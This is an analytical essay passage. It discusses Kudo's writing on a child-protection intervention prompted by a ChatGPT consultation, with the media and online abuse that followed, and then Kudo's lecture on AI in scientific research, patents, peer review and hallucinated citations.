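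A small calculation shows how this rule works. It is an illustration and does not appear in Kudo's note. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Leaving the family alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Intervention is the better choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

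If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for intervening is a 1/21 chance of danger, or about 5%. A center that follows this rule will intervene in many cases that turn out not to be dangerous. Among cases at the threshold, 20 out of 21 interventions would be false alarms. Aftercare is a routine part of the work because most of the people who need it may be in families where the danger was small.

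The threshold also depends on what happens after the intervention:

| Illustrative situation | C_FP | C_FN | Intervene above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Good aftercare halves the cost of a false alarm | 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Publicity and online abuse make a false alarm five times as costly | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Suppose a center hears from 100 families, each with a 10% chance of serious danger, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. Intervening in every case produces about 90 false alarms, or 90 units of harm, while staying away produces about 10 misses, or 200 units. Good aftercare cuts the harm from intervening to 45 units. Heavy publicity raises it to 450, so staying away from all 100 families would do less harm overall, even though someone is in real danger in ten or so of them. The children of famous parents could get less protection because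 an intervention would attract so much attention. This is a strong reason to treat news coverage and online abuse as part of child protection, as Kudo does.

The model leaves out the harm that a correct intervention can do. A daughter may feel terrible about her father's arrest even when he was dangerous. Kudo writes that such people may think, for example, that they made a parent lose a job or broke up the family. Aftercare helps them too. The model also leaves out responses between full intervention and none. A center may be able to send its own staff or keep a caller on the phone while it learns more. A milder response does less harm when it turns out to be unnecessary, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger.

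Kudo's order of priorities also needs one adjustment. There seems to be little reason to wait until the police have arrived to ask what the person wants, unless there is no time at all. Staff can ask at the start, say plainly that they may have to act anyway, and still call the police if they think the danger requires it. The answer may even help them judge the danger.

It is unclear whether the May case was a false positive. The daughter's account and the prosecutors' decision both suggest that the harm was limited. But the center had to decide that evening, based on a phone call, and the father has since reportedly admitted the violence. By Kudo's reasoning, the daughter's statement alone can't settle the matter either, because people who have been in real danger sometimes say similar things. The daughter's complaint that nobody had asked her is clearer.

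### From the police to the press

The center contacted the police at about 7 p.m., and the first news bulletins came at about 10.30 p.m. Kudo considers the story a matter of public interest because the police had arrested the serving manager of a professional team, who then resigned. But Kudo objects to how unconfirmed details circulated and invited abuse.

Even simple facts varied between reports. Kudo cites a bulletin by the broadcaster TBS, timed at 10.24 p.m., according to which the police had already released the father. Jiji Press put his release before dawn the next day. (TBS may have updated its headline without changing the time.)

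Many people suspected that the police had leaked news of the arrest. The legal news site Bengo4 asked the Tokyo police, who said they had not publicly announced it. Kudo thinks this is not enough to prove a leak in this case, but notes that investigators often pass information to reporters, and that people are sometimes punished socially before the criminal process is complete.

Kudo proposes that news organisations review how they use information from investigators, considering the burden on the person who sought help as well as fairness to the suspect. If later facts contradict the first report, they should publish them and examine what misunderstandings that report caused. Existing industry guidelines cover some of this. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association's 2008 guidelines warn that a suspect's statements usually reach reporters incomplete and through the police or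 lawyers, and that they may change over time. In 2023 the Japan Federation of Bar Associations asked the media to respect the dignity, privacy and wishes of crime victims and their families. Kudo mainly adds the duty to correct the impression left by the first story.

These duties would not have covered everything that hurt the daughter. The letter attributed to her became public at her father's press conference, and the comments against her that Kudo quotes followed its release, so better handling of police information would not have prevented them. A family, team or lawyer who releases such a letter ought to consider what it will expose its writer to, and reporters can leave out parts that readers do not need.

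Some people suggested on social media that the press should stop naming people who have only been arrested. Kudo understands why, because many readers take an arrest as proof of guilt. But if nobody is allowed to know whom the police have arrested, it becomes harder to check whether the police are using their powers properly. Kudo would rather help the public understand what an arrest means.

This is a good argument for publishing arrests in general, but it is weaker in cases of family violence, where naming the suspect usually identifies the victim too. Public understanding also improves slowly, and the abuse in this case began within a day. A compromise would be to publish the arrest of a public figure but withhold how the case came to light. People can judge police conduct without knowing which relative asked for help or how, and that information is what turns readers against her.

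### From the press to social media

After the first reports, people online speculated that the father was harsh at home or violent when drunk. After the letter appeared, they attacked the daughter, blaming her for escalating a family quarrel and making her father lose his job. Others said that AI had made the affair bigger or that the center had overreacted. The daughter had asked people not to be abusive or expose those involved.

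Kudo observes that the person who asks for help often has no control over the arrest, the coverage or the employer's response, yet is blamed for all of them. The blame is worse when the suspect is famous, because disappointed fans look for someone to be angry with. The attacks continued after the note appeared. On 5 June, Star News Korea (2026) published a statement in which the family's lawyers said that online abuse and media pressure had seriously harmed the children's health. They also said reporters had gathered near the home and taken photographs without permission, until the police had to come.

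Part of the public debate focused on ChatGPT, and Asia Business Daily described a growing controversy in Japan over its crisis features. Kudo recalls the argument from NOTE 60 that AI had served as a scapegoat in the Mie case, and says that this case raises some issues about AI but also many others. ChatGPT deserves some scrutiny, since it sent the daughter to an office whose powers she evidently did not understand. But it did not decide to call the police, and a clearer answer from it would have done nothing about the abuse she received afterwards.

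Kudo's remedies are weakest for this last stage. In the note, Kudo calls for help for people who suffer online abuse and for campaigns to teach the public that an arrest is not a conviction. The note proposes no duties for social media companies, which can act much faster than a campaign. The campaigns would not have protected the daughter either, because the people attacking her mostly accepted that something had happened and were angry that she had told anyone.

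Kudo's larger worry is that other young people will see all this and decide not to ask for help. That is plausible, and a fall in teenagers' calls to the 189 hotline after May 2026 would support it. Steady numbers would be harder to interpret, because many people also learned from the same coverage that the centers exist.

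## AI in scientific research

Less than two months after NOTE 70 appeared, Kudo lectured at Tohoku University on AI for Science, the Japanese government's policy of building AI into scientific research. The university's seminar series on the subject also covered AI that reasons scientifically on its own and AI for developing materials and drugs.

Kudo organised the lecture of 21 July 2026 around one passage of the basic plan for science and technology, which Japan's cabinet had adopted on 27 March. The government promises in this passage to free researchers for more creative work and to keep producing reliable, world-leading results. Kudo repeats both promises on the slides, with a question mark after each.

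### Single steps and the whole cycle

A scientist can use AI for one step of a project, such as searching the literature, suggesting a hypothesis or analysing data. AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, whose developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is used this way. People still choose the protein and decide what to do with the prediction. A more ambitious system runs the whole cycle, proposing a hypothesis, testing it, analysing the result and using that to choose the next hypothesis.

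Kudo takes this distinction from 2026 reports by the Japan Science and Technology Agency's research strategy centre. The slides leave open whether AI-driven science is a fifth paradigm, after experiment, theory, computer simulation and data-driven research.

If AI does only one step of the research, a researcher can check its output before anything else depends on it. In an automated cycle, a faulty measurement in the first round can affect every later experiment before anyone checks it, so people have to decide in advance where the system must stop for review.

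### The plan and the American partnership

In March 2026 Japan's education ministry adopted a strategy for intensive reform from fiscal 2026 to 2030 that covers both researchers' everyday use of AI and automated research. Its boldest target is to cut research and development time in important technologies to a tenth. The ministry also lists trustworthy AI among the country's challenges.

Japan has also joined the Genesis Mission, a US programme launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research and innovation within ten years. Kudo links the programme to American alarm at the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Japan became the programme's first international partner on 4 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The two governments plan to contribute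 $500 million each over five years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development* (2026). The money depends on future budgets, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. and Japan Commit $1 Billion to Joint Quantum and Advanced Computing* (2026).

According to the education ministry, the two countries had picked eleven areas for joint work by May, including fusion energy, materials design, automated laboratories and AI for mathematics. Kudo notes that researchers from each country will be able to use the other's computers, such as Japan's Fugaku, on the same terms as local researchers.

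The partnership is in tension with another aim of the basic plan, strategic autonomy. Kudo shows a July 2026 comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts China's best AI models a few months behind America's, and those of Japan, France, Canada and others one to two years behind. Using American computers will help Japanese scientists now but will also make them more dependent on a foreign government's programme.

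### Who can patent what AI invents

Kudo sits on the government subcommittee considering AI and patents. Several slides draw on a paper prepared for the subcommittee, Japan Patent Office (2025), *Issues for Consideration on the Patent System*. The office sorts inventions by how much AI contributed, using illustrative percentages and the example of an imaginary glue for assembling products in cold places.

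| Type of invention | AI's share | How the glue comes about | The office's view in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0% | People design, mix and test it | Conventional practice |
| Mostly human | 20% | People lead, and AI suggests ideas and analyses data | Already widespread |
| Mostly AI | 80% | A person states the need, a specialised AI leads the design, and people check and adjust | Possible in the near future |
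| Autonomous | 100% | AI notices the need and does everything else | Far off |

The office raises six questions:

- whether something that AI produced counts as an invention at all
- who the inventor is, and whether it could be the AI
- whether AI-written text counts as prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge whether an invention is new
- whether examiners should expect more of an ordinary expert who has AI tools
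- whether applicants should have to describe the AI they used
- whether a business already using something that AI invented on its own may continue after someone else patents it

On 4 March 2026, Japan's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal over a patent application that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese centre for software law. Under current law, therefore, only inventions with a human inventor can be patented.

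Cases in which a person took part but AI did the creative work are harder to settle. Japanese courts define an inventor as someone who contributed creatively to working out an invention's technical features, so in these cases there might be no inventor and no patent. The Japan Patent Office suggested a more flexible reading, which might include people who build a specialised AI for a particular invention. According to the minutes of the 54th meeting of the office's Patent System Subcommittee, in June 2025, Kudo welcomed the attention to developers but pointed out that they usually have contracts with the users of their AI. Patent law may not be the right place to reward them. Another member doubted that current law leaves much unprotected, since a developer can patent a new AI itself, and a result that took only a slightly better prompt may be too obvious to deserve a patent.

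Kudo also discussed prior art. Someone could use AI to publish thousands of chemical formulas that nobody knows how to make, and an examiner might then reject a patent application from the first person to make one of them. Kudo supported asking whether an expert could make the substance from the published text. The patent office would not ask whether AI wrote the text, and Kudo agreed because that is hard to verify.

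Kudo judges on the slides that AI is unlikely to invent entirely on its own in the near term. This closely follows the Japan Patent Office's view of April 2025, which subcommittee members questioned at the time. According to the office's minutes of the 53rd meeting, a business federation's representative warned that autonomous invention might come sooner than expected, especially in computing. A member who works with start-ups described companies that gave an AI their logs and images, asked it what features their product should have, and applied for patents on the answers. Examiners had already finished reviewing several of these applications.

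AI's results in mathematics have since made the judgment look more doubtful. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found by AI had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

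None of these results is a patentable invention, because Japanese law defines an invention as an advanced technical idea that uses the laws of nature, and a theorem uses none. But they show that AI can have original ideas, so the argument for Kudo's judgment now depends mostly on the physical work that inventions require. A person or a robot has to mix the glue and test it in the cold. A research institute told the Patent Office in an interview that robots already make and measure new inorganic materials, with people making fine adjustments. Kudo's judgment is therefore most plausible for inventions that need a laboratory and least plausible for software.

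### Peer review under strain

Kudo then turns to what is already happening in research, starting with peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before publication. The examples come from large AI conferences, where the number of papers has grown sharply. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that submissions to one of them, ICLR, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

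According to one slide, AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The figure comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. Researchers had grown suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for odd statistical analyses, and one offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference's papers and reviews, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*. Pangram ran its software on all 75,800 reviews and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated. The software sorts text into five levels, from fully human to fully AI, with three degrees of AI editing in between.

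To test for false alarms, Pangram ran the same software on the conference's 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. It classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. Even if the real rate of false alarms were 1 in 1,000, only about 76 of the 75,800 reviews would be wrongly flagged. False alarms therefore cannot explain much of the 21%, unless people's writing has changed a great deal since 2022.

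The test is less informative about reviews that people wrote with AI's help. ICLR let reviewers use AI to polish their text, and a reviewer might read a paper carefully and then have a chatbot turn rough notes into prose. The 2022 reviews include no such cases, so they can't be used to measure how often the software would label one fully AI-generated. Pangram also tested its own product. The 21% is good evidence that reviewers used AI heavily, but not that a fifth of them let it judge the papers.

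According to Kudo's slides, 53 papers accepted by the NeurIPS 2025 conference contained 100 hallucinated citations (references to works that do not exist), although three to five reviewers had read each paper. The figures come from *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, for which Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero, another detection company, scanned 4,841 papers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* gives the number of affected papers as 51. Either count is about 1% of the papers, but a far smaller share of the citations was invented, roughly one in 2,400 if the average paper has 50 references.

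GPTZero also has a product to sell, but outsiders can check its result by looking for the cited work, which is more direct than checking a judgment about writing style. A missing work shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked the reference. It does not prove that AI invented the reference, since people garble references too, or that the paper's findings are wrong.

arXiv, the main site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, punishes this kind of carelessness. In May 2026 it said that authors who submit unchecked AI output could face a one-year ban. Its scientific director requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026), such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, a reputable outlet must accept an author's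 papers before arXiv will, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

ICLR adopted a similar policy for reviews. Reviewers who make false claims or cite invented references may have their own papers rejected, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. Both policies sensibly punish errors that anyone can verify, so no one's career has to depend on an AI detector's score. The drawback is that a reviewer who has AI write the whole review will go unpunished if the result is plausible.

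Kudo also asks whether papers now contain more errors in the text itself. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 published papers. The average number it found in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The researchers then checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83% of them. In a separate test the software found 60% of the errors they had planted. A rough correction is

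real mistakes per paper ≈ mistakes reported × 0.83 ÷ 0.60

which gives about 5 in 2021 and 8 in 2025. The rise is real only if the software worked equally well on old and new papers, and the study does not tie it to authors' use of AI. Kudo is right to put the point as a question.

The same technology can help reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because an overworked reviewer has to check each one. According to Kudo, NeurIPS 2026 ran a large randomised trial of AI-assisted reviewing, which should be better evidence of whether such tools help in practice.

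### Bias, paperwork and the researcher's job

AI may also influence which research people do. Kudo, citing a 2025 article by Lin in *Nature*, warns that AI models learn from human citation patterns, so they tend to recommend famous researchers and much-cited papers and to overlook unusual work. If funders rely on such models, they unintentionally let these recommendations determine what counts as important.

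Kudo illustrates the danger with a diagram comparing the scientific knowledge that people have recognised with what a heavily biased AI and a less biased one could recognise. The diagram presents a hypothesis and contains no data. It is labelled a provisional sketch in a note on the slide, which adds that the sizes and overlap of the areas need more thought.

The models got their biases from people, so the useful comparison is between researchers with AI and researchers without it. The Jacobian counterexample shows that AI can find things people have missed, but that was in mathematics, where the answer could be checked quickly. An AI's recommendations on grant proposals can't be checked the same way, because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have discovered.

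On another slide, Kudo raises the possibility that AI for Science focuses on the wrong tasks. Kudo quotes a Japanese metascience group, which studies how research works. In May 2026, the group asked whether researchers would rather have AI handle grant applications, reports and event planning. Automating these tasks would serve the government's promise of more time for creative work more directly than automating the creative work itself. But if AI makes applications easy to write, funders may receive far more of them, as conferences have with papers.

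Kudo expects AI to change researchers' jobs too. Researchers might become editors of papers that AI writes, or all become principal investigators, the people who run a laboratory and direct others' work. "But is that fun?" Kudo asks. The question matters because enjoyment is one reason people accept the long training and insecure jobs of a scientific career. It is also unclear how future principal investigators would learn to spot a bad result if AI did the experiments, since they usually learn this by doing years of experiments themselves.

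### Prediction without understanding

Kudo's last concern is that an AI system may predict something correctly without anyone knowing why. Science has traditionally valued understanding how things work. Researchers are developing ways to explain AI's predictions, but Kudo thinks people may care less about explanations as the predictions become more useful.

That would not always be a loss. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But it becomes a problem when conditions change, because people who don't know why a prediction works can't easily tell when it will stop working. Elsewhere in the lecture, Kudo gives the example of a model that fits a small sample too closely and may fail on data from a different population.

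Kudo credits the next step of the argument to the philosopher Makoto Kureha, who wrote about AI and the alienation of science in the Japanese journal *Kagaku* in 2026. Scientific institutions developed on the assumption that people do the research. Kureha argues that if AI undermines that assumption, the institutions need rebuilding.

Seven weeks after the lecture, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expressed a related worry in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can solve major problems, but say the real goal is understanding and solving problems is only a proxy for it. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

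Kudo is concerned about black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can follow, but the medallists' concern also applies to reasoning that is open to inspection. A computer can check every line of a mathematical proof, yet mathematicians may still not see why the theorem is true or what else it implies. Better tools for explaining AI would therefore address only part of the medallists' concern. Kureha's call to rebuild institutions could address more of it, for example if journals and prize committees gave as much credit for explaining an AI's result as for obtaining it first.
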